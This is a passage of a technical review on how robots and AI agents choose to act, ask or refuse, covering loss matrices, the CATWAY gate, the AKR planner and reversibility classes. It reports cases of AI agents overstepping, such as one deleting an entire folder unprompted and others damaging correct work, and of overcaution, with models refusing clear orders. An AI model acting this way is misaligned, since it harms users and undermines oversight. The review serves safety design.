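With the small program that diagnoses 99% of grasp failures from the wrist sensor's readings, a robot's average penalty would be about 1.6, including the repair. Asking a person who is never wrong would bring the penalty to 2, even if the question itself added only 1. The robot should therefore check its wrist sensor before it says anything.

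The language models made much poorer use of the same data, which they received as ten lines of text. With the text alone, four of the six were right 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause. Qwen2.5-VL reached 51%, but only when it also had the images. For Qwen2.5-VL, reading the sensor carries a total penalty of 0.5 + 11 − 5.1, or about 6.4. Asking carries a total penalty of 5.5 if the penalty for a question is 3, and 8.5 if it is 6, so the model should ask in the first case and read the sensor in the second. Cosmos-Reason2, a model built for physical reasoning, did no better with the readings than without them, so checking the sensor would be wasted effort.

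It would make sense to have the small program read the sensor and pass its conclusion to the language model as a sentence. Pathak and Krishna tried something close to this for detection failures, in which the robot can't find its target. Two of the models picked the right cause 90% and 100% of the time once they were given the relevant fact in a sentence.

### Three actions and four kinds of order

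A failed grasp always has a right repair, but some orders have no right way to carry them out. Derner's gate, CATWAY, covers these by sorting orders into four conditions: clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) and unsafe. The robot can execute the order, ask about it or refuse it, with these losses:

| What the robot does | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
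| Executes | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Asks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Penalties are measured in units of one unnecessary question. The penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe order equals 1 for the question plus a one in 20 chance that the person insists and the robot goes ahead, which has a penalty of 20.

The gate picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an order is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. Executing it costs 20 × (1 − p) and asking costs p + 2 × (1 − p), so the robot should execute when

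18 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 18/19, or about 0.95. If the doubt is between clear and ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. Between clear and infeasible, it is 2/3. The same 90% confidence that an order is clear is therefore enough if the robot might have the wrong cup in mind, but not if it might hurt someone.

When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes if

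P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

and refuses if

4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3

Otherwise, the robot asks. If an order is 90% likely to be clear, 4% ambiguous, 3% infeasible and 3% unsafe, the left-hand side of the first formula is 0.90 and the right-hand side is 0.80, so the robot executes the order. Moving one percentage point from clear to unsafe lowers the left-hand side to 0.89 and raises the right-hand side to 0.98, so the robot asks.

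The gate refuses an order only when the order is fairly likely to be unsafe. If an order can only be clear or unsafe, the gate refuses when the chance that it is unsafe is above 60% and asks when that chance is between about 5% and 60%. It never refuses an order merely for being ambiguous, because asking always carries a lower penalty than refusing.

Derner describes the losses as a stated preference, not an estimate, and the loss of 20 for executing an unsafe order looks too low for many homes. It makes that error no worse than 20 needless questions, so the robot may execute an order that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. That may be fair if the danger is a scratched table, but most people would answer far more than 20 questions to avoid a burn. At a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises from 18/19 to 998/999, which few confidence scores could support. Raising this loss makes the robot ask in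 some cases where it would have acted, but does not change the rule for refusing.

### Why a unanimous vote can mislead the gate

The gate needs a probability for each of the four conditions. Derner has the language model classify each order ten times, as a vote, then rate the order's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in one further answer. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into probabilities, combines the vote with the three ratings. Derner fitted it to 432 labelled household orders and used it unchanged in every test.

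Using the vote alone would have been simpler, but the ten answers usually agree. Depending on the model, they were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the household orders used for fitting. Ten identical votes can't literally mean 100%, so Derner adds a small number, ν, to the count for each condition. If all ten answers are "clear", the probability of clear is (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and each of the others gets ν / (10 + 4ν). Putting these into the rule for executing gives

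10 + ν > 25ν

so the robot executes only if ν is below 10/24, or about 0.417. This one number decides every unanimous vote at once. Below it, the robot carries out every order that all ten answers call clear. Above it, the robot asks about every one.

Derner tested three models, each with and without a short reasoning step. In two of these six set-ups, the value of ν that best fit the household orders was above the limit, and a gate using only the vote never executed a clear order in any test. One of the two was Gemma 4 without reasoning, with a ν of 0.447. The next lower value on Derner's grid, 0.398, would have raised the probability that an order was clear after a unanimous vote from 88.6% to 89.7%, and the robot would have executed every order with such a vote.

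Asking even when Gemma's vote was unanimously "clear" was defensible at home, where 38 of 199 such votes were wrong. In new settings, all 42 were right, so none of those questions were needed. The three ratings solve this because they still vary when the vote is unanimous. With them included, the gate executed 89% to 100% of these orders in the new settings.

### How the gate performed

Derner tested the gate on 441 other household orders, 181 orders for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 navigation orders from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The table gives the average loss per order across the six set-ups.

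| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | Factory and delivery | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite, with stated probabilities instead of a vote | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Vote with one fitted threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Vote with a conformal rule like KnowNo's | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
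| Prompt that only asks for a decision | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model that writes the robot's plan, with no gate | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

On household orders, CATWAY beat each of the last three methods in all six set-ups. Outside the home, its lead was statistically significant in about half of the comparisons, and it never did significantly worse. However, those three methods had no labelled examples to learn from. CATWAY had no significant advantage outside the home over the two voting methods fitted on the same household data. The method with one fitted threshold acts on the most probable condition if its probability is high enough and asks otherwise, so it can still execute, ask or refuse. Having three actions may therefore matter more than having a separate threshold for each kind of doubt.

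The lower losses came partly from caution. At home, CATWAY asked a question about 29% of orders and executed 72% of the clear ones, while the plain prompt asked about 23% and executed 92%. An owner would notice CATWAY questioning or refusing the other 28% of clear orders. Running the gate before every skill would also require 220 model answers for a 20-step task.

The tests included 142 unsafe orders, and CATWAY executed none of them with any model. Of its 852 decisions on these orders, 849 were immediate refusals and three were questions. It did not execute the orders even when a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

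With zero failures in 142 orders, we can only be 95% confident that each set-up's failure rate is no higher than 2.1%, so the true rate could still be one in 50. The 852 decisions don't tighten this limit much, because they cover the same 142 orders six times. The other methods also rarely failed, with the plain prompt executing one unsafe order in 852 decisions and the prompt with the losses executing four. Even the gap between four and zero could be chance. These orders may have been easy to recognise as unsafe.

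The experiment also left out most of what makes a robot's decisions hard. The models read accurate written descriptions of each scene, so they never had to notice that a cup was hot or that a child had walked in. No robot moved, even in simulation. The scripted person always resolved an ambiguity with one clear reply. All three models were small, and stronger models might need the gate less. A model from the same family as one of the three drafted many of the orders, and Derner was the only person who checked the labels.

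Derner followed good practice by choosing CATWAY from 120 variants using only the household data set aside for fitting. But he had already seen test results when he drew up the list of variants and the rule for choosing among them, so he may have favoured designs that happened to suit these tests. The losses in the table are therefore probably somewhat too low, and testing on new orders written by other people would give a better estimate.

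### Telling a model what errors cost

Writing the losses into the prompt would be much simpler than building a gate. Derner cites three studies that test whether this works, all on written questions or office decisions rather than robots.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Instructing them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

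Wang and colleagues then used separate software to apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hard exam, this reduced the losses of all ten models, in several cases by more than 80%. But every model still scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was far too high, and applying the threshold externally doesn't correct that.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Models from 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of science questions under this rule. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble under the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could work out that refusing was best, but usually failed to when they also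 had to answer a question and judge their own confidence. Splitting the work into three prompts helped a good deal when the penalty for errors was high, but made the models refuse too often when it was low.

Reasoning seems to help models choose between acting and escalating. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations, then decided whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that kind of case. Some prompts also stated that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which meant a model should act only if its prediction had more than a 75% chance of being right. Without reasoning, adding this cost statement raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. Adding both the statement and reasoning raised it to 79%, and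 raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models' default thresholds differ widely. With no costs in the prompt, GPT-5-mini acted on most cases once accuracy passed 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed 91%. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore change its threshold unintentionally. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation made its decisions almost perfect, but a line of ordinary code can also do that calculation.

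A model can abstain often without following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in that format then changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. They barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right.

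The newer models in Derner's own experiment did better. Stating the loss matrix cut their average loss by about 30% in the home test and by 44% and 53% in the other two, compared with the plain prompt. In those other two, all three models with a reasoning step did about as well with the stated losses as with CATWAY. But the largest loss in the experiment was only 20, so the result doesn't show that these models would respond sensibly to a loss of 1,000.

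A designer can test whether a model uses the penalty stated in its prompt by changing only that number. If the model's decisions stay the same, it isn't using the number. Even if they change, it helps to keep the threshold in separate code, where anyone can read it and rewording the prompt doesn't alter it.

### When people tire of questions

Robots that ask more questions tend to succeed more often. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated home robot to find the particular cup or bowl a user wanted by asking yes-or-no questions. In unfamiliar rooms it succeeded 90% of the time, but it asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. A version that learned by copying examples asked 1.5 times as many as it needed and succeeded 48% of the time. When they trained robots with different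 question budgets, success rose with the budget. They suggest letting users choose the budget, since some would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions. Their simulated user was another language model, so the experiments did not measure how much the questions would annoy a person.

There is little evidence on how long real people stay patient. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), a laboratory study, all 38 participants helped a robot through repeated failures, though one pair stopped after several requests and called the experimenter, who told them to follow the robot's instructions. Participants in an hour-long study are likely to be more patient than someone who has had the robot for months and is busy cooking dinner.

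When an owner tires of questions, each question counts as a larger loss, and Chow's rule lowers the confidence the robot needs before it acts. That can be dangerous. If every loss in CATWAY's "asks" row doubles, the robot executes an order that might be unsafe once it is 89% sure that the order is clear, instead of 95%. The acceptable chance that the order is unsafe doubles to 11%. A limit on the chance of an unsafe action would prevent this. When Derner added one to the gate, the average loss rose by no more than 0.004 per order. With such a limit, a robot whose owner is tired of questions can still guess which cup to bring, but it has to refuse or wait when someone could get hurt.

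Tired people may also start to say yes without listening. If the owner approves everything, asking no longer prevents mistakes. Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm an order unchanged after a question. A rising rate may mean that the robot is asking about orders that were already clear, or that people have stopped paying attention to the questions. In either case, the robot should ask less often, and only when a wrong guess would do real harm.

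### Saying no

Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues, which found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. This is a reason to assign a larger loss to needless refusals, but not to take more risks. If the loss from refusing a clear order doubles from 4 to 8, CATWAY refuses a possibly unsafe order only when the chance that it is clear is below 2/9, instead of 2/5. The threshold for executing stays at 18/19, so CATWAY asks about the orders it no longer refuses. The preference may depend on how the attempt turns out. People may prefer a robot that brings the wrong mug to one that brings nothing, but not one that drops the mug.

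A good explanation can make a refusal easier to accept. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people who had watched a robot state its limitations were slightly more willing to use it (an average rating of 4.57 against 4.26). Zhu and Williams studied orders that were both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities, and concluded that a robot should always mention the rule the order would break. If a robot refuses to carry boiling water past a toddler and says only that the pan is too heavy, its owner may pour out half the water and ask again.

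## Whether thresholds should differ by type of action

Chow's rule gives different thresholds for different actions, because the harm from a wrong action is one of its inputs. Derner's loss matrix, for example, yields thresholds of 2/3, 5/6 and 18/19 for different kinds of doubt. But many systems apply one threshold to everything. KnowNo uses a single threshold for all the steps it plans. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) applied one threshold to every prediction of what a person in a kitchen would do next.

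A single threshold may be fine when every error does about the same small amount of harm. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm help with three tabletop tasks, such as completing a sum with numbered blocks. They told the model to wait whenever more than one move was plausible. That rule suits tasks where the worst mistake is a misplaced object, but a household robot does a wider range of jobs.

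### Four requests to one robot

Suppose that declining costs 1 and a correct action costs nothing. With invented costs for the wrong actions, Chow's rule gives these thresholds:

| Request | Cost of a wrong action | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the keys are | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Fetch a mug | 5 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| Pour hot water | 100 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
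| Hand over medicine | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 1 in 2,000 |

The figure for medicine is an average. Most mix-ups would do little harm, but a few could put someone in hospital.

Now suppose the household makes 100 requests: 40 about keys, 50 for mugs, 8 for hot water and 2 for medicine. The robot is 95% sure of its answer for half of the requests of each kind and 99.99% sure for the other half. Its scores are perfectly calibrated.

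| Policy | Questions asked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 128.5 |
| One threshold of 0.9995 | 50 | 50.3 |
| A separate threshold for each kind of request | 5 | 13.5 |

With the lenient threshold, a single medicine request accounts for 100 of the 128.5. With the strict one, 45 of the 50 questions are about keys and mugs, and those questions prevent errors worth only about 8. No other single threshold does better than 50.3 with these scores.

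### Why medicine needs a barcode check

Setting a threshold of 0.9995 in the software is easier than showing that the score supports it. Showing this would take about 6,000 error-free handovers, or more than eight years of data from a household that makes two medicine requests a day. The score may also stay high when the robot is wrong, for example if two boxes from the same manufacturer differ only in the dose printed on them.

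Checking an answer against other parts of the same system doesn't help much. Quartey points out that one mistaken identification can affect the task description, the input to the robot's skill and the robot's picture of the room, so they may agree only because they share the mistake.

A barcode provides separate evidence. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that reads square barcodes on equipment, and 27 of the 4,709 values it read were wrong (0.57%). Suppose a home robot's scanner wrongly approved 0.57% of the wrong boxes. The camera would then need to pick the right box only about 92% of the time to keep wrong handovers below one in 2,000, provided the two kinds of error were unrelated. The scanner's real rate of wrong approvals would probably be lower, because a misread code would also have to match the right medicine.

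The barcode identifies only the box, so the robot also has to check who is taking the medicine and whether they have already had today's dose. For this request, a list of facts to verify is more useful than a very high threshold.

### The lunar-robot planner

Huang and colleagues built a planner around such lists and published it in November 2026. It is for robots that maintain an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes each step, and a separate rule, called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), decides whether the rover may carry it out.

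In the main example, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it failed. The spare listed in the inventory doesn't work. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one ruins its connector, which the rover can't repair. The rover needs permission from Earth to remove one. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

AKR keeps a list of facts and marks each one true, false or undecided. Only measurements and trusted survey data can change a mark. The inventory can't, and neither can anything the language model claims. Each action has preconditions, such as "the destination is empty". Writing κ for the list, pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, and l for any one of them, the rule is:

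- if a is reversible, it may go ahead when κ ⊭ ¬l for every l in pre(a), meaning that no precondition is known to be false
- if a is irreversible, it may go ahead only when κ ⊨ l for every l in pre(a), meaning that every precondition is known to be true

The two conditions differ only in how they treat undecided facts, which never block a reversible action and always block an irreversible one. The rule therefore needs no probabilities.

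When undecided facts block an irreversible action, AKR looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them in time. Reading a label takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item already in the gripper takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read its label and pick it up again. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If nothing can settle the facts in time, the rover stops and reports which action it can't take. It may try a reversible action on an unverified assumption only once. If the attempt fails, it has to check the assumption before relying on it again.

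Huang and colleagues prove that if measurements are always correct, AKR never carries out an irreversible action on a false precondition, however bad the language model or the inventory is. This is because the rover takes an irreversible step only when every precondition is marked true on the list, and with correct measurements, everything marked true is true.

The study compared AKR with two uniform rules from older planners. One requires verifying every precondition before every action, and the other allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. This is close to a direct test of whether different actions need different standards of evidence. The study tested each rule in 21,000 fast simulated trials with error-free measurements and in 27 runs of a detailed physics simulation. A hazardous action is an irreversible one that the rover carries out when a precondition is false.

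| Result | AKR | Verify before every action | Act unless known false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trials with a hazardous action | 0 | 0 | About 7% |
| Successful detailed runs, out of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

The lenient rule failed mostly because the rover had not checked a precondition. Huang and colleagues replayed 2,033 of the rule's hazardous trials and found that the rover had never checked the false precondition in 1,405 of them. A measurement had been inconclusive in 616, and an inventory entry was wrong in the other 12. In a further 28,000 trials, permission from Earth was refused about half the time. The rover never pulled out a module before permission arrived when it used AKR, but it did so in all but one trial under the lenient rule.

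The detailed simulation included other runs, some with dangerous proposals that the researchers planted. In 58 runs with AKR, the rover faced 23 proposals for an irreversible action with an undecided precondition. The language model made 19 of them during normal operation. AKR held back all 23, and in 17 of the 19 cases where it then scheduled measurements, a single label reading was enough. In 36 runs under the lenient rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. Six times it set cargo down on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

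The strict uniform rule was just as safe as AKR, so the argument for treating the two kinds of action differently depends on how much time the strict rule wastes. The median mission took only about 10% longer under the strict rule. The gap is wider when each run is compared with the fastest run on the same mission. The median AKR run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest, against 1.50 times for the strict rule. These times exclude the language model's processing time, which was a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR and 1,080 under the strict rule.

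The rover also got stuck in 328 of the 21,000 trials under the strict rule. In nearly all of these, it had not determined what it was holding or whether it was holding anything. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but the rule didn't allow it to put anything down until it had verified that the spot was free. A home robot with a jar in its only hand could get stuck in the same way.

AKR's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its measurements. When Huang and colleagues added random measurement errors, AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, but took them in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5% and 4 of 1,000 at 10%. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong, which leaves some margin. But the added errors were independent, whereas dust on a lens could spoil many readings in a row.

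Huang and colleagues also tested two conventional space software systems that follow prewritten procedures. Neither completed any of the seven missions with unforeseen complications, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on them. After engineers rewrote the procedures for six of those missions, one conventional system completed four and the other completed all six. On routine deliveries, the conventional systems took about 470 seconds and AKR took 1,201. These results probably reflect the language model's planning more than the rule for irreversible actions.

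### Ways of sorting actions

AKR works only if someone has correctly sorted the actions into reversible and irreversible. Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if the rover's reversible actions can't restore the earlier state. They judge this by what the action does when it works as intended, so picking up an item counts as reversible. But the rover sometimes dropped things, and five of the 58 AKR runs failed because an item landed where the rover couldn't pick it up. Driving is normally reversible too, but in 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft ground, and months of commands failed to free it.

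A home robot can open the front door and close it again, but if a child has gone out in the meantime, closing it makes things worse by shutting the child outside. Opening the door is reversible only if nobody can walk through, which the robot would have to check first.

Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on where it happens and what is nearby. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) had a simulated arm learn to push a cube across a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, the cube left the table just as often, but the arm could always get it back.

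A robot can't reliably tell which case it is in by prompting a language model. When Shaik and Venkataraman prompted Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, to judge from camera images whether the robot could still recover, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. A small classifier trained on the model's internal signals scored above 0.95, but such classifiers did not transfer to different families of task. Once the cube was sliding towards the edge, even a controller with perfect knowledge couldn't stop it because the arm couldn't reach round in front, so the robot has to apply the threshold before it pushes.

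Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted the actions of software agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. In all eight tests where someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. A robot could make a similar mistake by returning a plastic bowl to a hob that someone has since switched on.

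An action's reversibility is a weak indicator of how much harm it can do. *Do-Undo Bench* (2025) gives opening a drawer as an example of a reversible action and cutting paper as an irreversible one. But opening a drawer into a toddler's face does much more harm than cutting the wrong sheet of scrap paper. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in their second-strictest class, where the agent asks every time. That may be sensible for software that occasionally controls a machine, but a home robot would have to ask before moving a mug.

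Sorting by force or energy works better for collisions. A 2 kg arm carries a quarter of a joule at half a metre a second and 4 joules at two metres a second, so slowing down removes most of the danger. Engineers can measure speed and force without relying on the robot's understanding of the scene, and can limit both with hardware. But sorting this way misses dangerous actions that take almost no force, such as handing over the wrong pills or turning on a gas tap. It would also restrict harmless actions that take a lot of force, such as moving a heavy sofa in an empty flat.

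Who is nearby matters a great deal when the harm is immediate, but less when it comes later, as when a robot leaves a knife on a low table and a child finds it an hour afterwards. In an empty room, nobody can stop the robot or answer its question, and its actions can still do damage. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots that puts separate thresholds on different stages of a task, blocked a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner then found another route. A threshold for "carrying a cup" would have missed this danger because it came from the route.

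The last option is to treat speech as safe and movement as dangerous. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does something like this in its scheme of twelve action classes, which counts recommendations as fully reversible but not payments. This makes sense in an office where a colleague reviews the recommendation, but not for a driver who has already followed a spoken direction onto a desert track, or for someone who has walked onto a wet floor. Some speech does harm even when it is accurate. A robot that tells a caller nobody will be home until Sunday can't take it back. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their strictest class.

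Each of these four tests covers a different part of the expected harm, such as how long it lasts or whether someone could prevent it. A designer can use all four to find an action's worst plausible outcome, but should then sort actions by how severe and how likely that outcome is.

### The case for one strict threshold

A single strict threshold has the advantage that the robot can't put a request in the wrong class. Sufi, with help from an AI, reviewed 148 of the draft labels in the software scheme. He agreed with only 75 and wanted a stricter class for most of the rest. One reviewer who is also an author can't establish which labels were right, but even careful people evidently disagree about them.

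Sorting errors can cause large losses. Suppose the home robot mistakes 1% of medicine requests for requests to fetch an ordinary object. At a confidence of 0.95, it would act on those misclassified requests, with an expected loss of 100 each, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. Averaged over all medicine requests at that confidence, the sorting errors add a loss of about 1 per request, which is about the same as asking every time.

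The robot should sort objects cautiously. At a confidence of 0.95, skipping the question saves 0.75 if the object is a mug and loses 99 if it is medicine, so the robot should treat the object as a mug only if the chance that it is medicine is below about 0.75%. It should put anything it can't classify in the strictest class, which is also Waghmare and Sufi's default, because putting a mug there only leads to one needless question.

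Fixed rules, such as treating everything from the bathroom cabinet as medicine, are safer than relying on the model's estimate of the stakes. In one test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. It deleted everything without asking for confirmation.

Separate thresholds also have the drawback that each class needs its own calibration data, but the lenient classes need very little. Fourteen error-free trials are enough to support the threshold for mugs, and about 300 are enough for hot water. Medicine needs thousands, and would still need them under a single strict threshold, because choosing 10,000 mugs correctly doesn't show that the robot can tell pill boxes apart.

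Some older evidence suggests that separate thresholds can also correct a faulty score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* cites a proof that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, some set of thresholds, one for each possible answer, is at least as accurate as a single threshold at the same rate of declining. In a test that sorted pixels of farmland images into five types, such as potatoes and bare soil, separate thresholds did better at every rate. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, compared a single threshold with separate ones for different regions of the data and found that separate thresholds helped simple classifiers more than advanced ones.

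This benefit should shrink as scores improve, but the difference in harm between a wrong mug and a wrong pill won't. A designer should therefore base the thresholds on the consequences of errors and improve the score separately. Changing how the system computes the score means checking every class again. Du and colleagues combined repeated answers from one model in three ways and found that calibration differed substantially, although accuracy barely changed. A threshold of 0.8 would allow a different share of errors with each method.

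Users may also find it confusing if a robot fetches one thing without asking but asks about another. There seems to be little direct evidence on this, but it depends on how the designer defines the classes of action. A rule such as "it always checks before it handles medicine or anything hot" is easy to remember. A single threshold on a hidden score is arguably harder to predict, because the robot may ask about a mug one day and fetch the same mug without asking the next. In the example of 100 requests, the strict robot asks 50 questions, and only five are about hot water or medicine, so an owner who has just approved the other 45, about keys and mugs, may well approve the wrong pills.

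Classes that depend on the situation are less predictable. If a child keeps running in and out of the kitchen, the robot could switch back and forth between two thresholds. Gaus and colleagues used separate on and off thresholds for a wearable device, which suggests a remedy. The robot could switch to the stricter threshold as soon as it sees the child, and return to the looser one only after the child has been gone for several minutes.

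Using a few classes of action need not make a system much harder to audit, though the strongest point in favour of a single threshold is that an inspector has only one number to check. AKR's rule fits in two lines, and the financial scheme lists which of its twelve classes an agent may and may not use. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on AI for clinical decisions, sets one limit on how often the system's set of possible diagnoses may miss the true one and another on harmful actions in severe cases, then tests both on separate data.

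Auditing whether the labels are right is harder. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its own rules correctly, but they acknowledge that those checks can't show that the rules themselves are correct. An inspector of a home robot would have to read the list of classes and look for mistakes, such as a rule that classifies "open the front door" as harmless.

### One threshold, a few classes or a cost for each situation

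A more ambitious design computes the harm afresh in every situation. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, tested this on software that warns a simulated wheeled robot of trouble about five seconds ahead. The simplest version treated all failures alike. A second used fixed classes, in which straying from the path cost 1, a near miss cost 5 and a collision cost 25. A third multiplied those costs by

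1 + 0.5 × speed + 1.0 × sensor uncertainty + 1.5 × closeness to an obstacle

where each factor runs from 0 to 1. A near miss could therefore cost anything from 5 to 20. The third version also gave costs more weight in training when obstacles were close or the sensors were unreliable.

The table gives the share of dangerous events that each version caught, followed by the share of safe moments that set off a false alarm.

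| Test | All failures alike | Fixed classes | Cost for each situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses, each version at its own setting | 85.1% / 14% | 98.5% / 33% | 99.8% / 50% |
| Near misses, at equal false-alarm rates | Not compared | 98.4% / 33% | 98.6% / 33% |
| Collisions, in separate runs | 85.0% / 24% | 96.6% / 41% | 98.4% / 80% |

Computing the cost for each situation made almost no difference when false-alarm rates were equal. Most of its apparent advantage came from raising more alarms, and Ferzana concludes that fixed classes are more practical for most uses. The fixed classes also raised more false alarms than the simplest version, which may explain much of their gain. These figures are for a simple statistical model, and a stronger one caught at least 99.8% of near misses with or without cost classes.

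Ferzana's robot drove around an arena with eight round obstacles, so its situations didn't vary much. In a home, the harm from one type of action can vary greatly. If a pour goes wrong, the harm score might be 3 for cold water, 100 for hot water, and 1,000 for hot water within reach of a toddler, giving thresholds of about 0.67, 0.99 and 0.999. But the robot can choose among these by answering two yes-or-no questions, whether the water is hot and whether a child is near, without computing a new harm score for every pour. It should use a lower threshold only after verifying the answers, as AKR verifies facts before an irreversible step.

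Combining several risks into one score can hide the most serious one. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) addresses this by checking three kinds of risk separately before using the combined score. The robot rejects an order if either of two risk scores exceeds its limit (0.80 for one, 0.85 for the other), and checks with the user if the third exceeds 0.40. Otherwise, it executes the order if the combined score is at most 0.30, checks with the user if the score is between 0.30 and 0.70, and rejects the order above that. The separate limits are a good idea, but these values look lenient. If the combined score were a plain average, an order that scored 0.79 on one of the first two risks and zero on the others would average 0.26, and the robot would carry it out.

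For most home robots, dividing actions into a few classes seems best. Guarding only the most dangerous class helps a lot, at least in software. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused AI agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work while trying to fix it. A gate that blocked only irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed cut this damage by about 72%. The agents still confessed to many mistakes they hadn't made, but far fewer of those confessions led to damage.

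The number of classes can stay small because merging two similar ones does little harm. If the home robot used the mug threshold of 0.8 for questions about keys, it would waste at most 0.6 of a question per request. If it used 0.8 for medicine, a single request could carry an expected loss of 400. Three classes would be enough for the four requests in the first table: one for keys and mugs, one for hot water, and one for medicine, with the barcode check.

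## Testing the policy before and after deployment

A robot with well-chosen thresholds can still behave badly. A strict threshold for hot water does nothing if the language model doesn't detect that the water is hot, and a cautious prompt may make the robot decline orders it could safely carry out. A designer can find such faults only by testing the complete system and counting both wrong actions and needless declines. Some published tests don't count needless declines.

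### Two benchmarks for declining

Wu and colleagues found in a survey that 32.4% of 500 questions for a robot lacked necessary context. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, released in December 2025, contains 3,272 questions about indoor scenes, half of which an agent should decline and half of which it can answer. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of the questions it should have declined, whereas people declined 91.17%. The model declined 86% of the questions for which evidence was plainly missing, but only 4% of those that could refer to several objects, compared with 89% for people.

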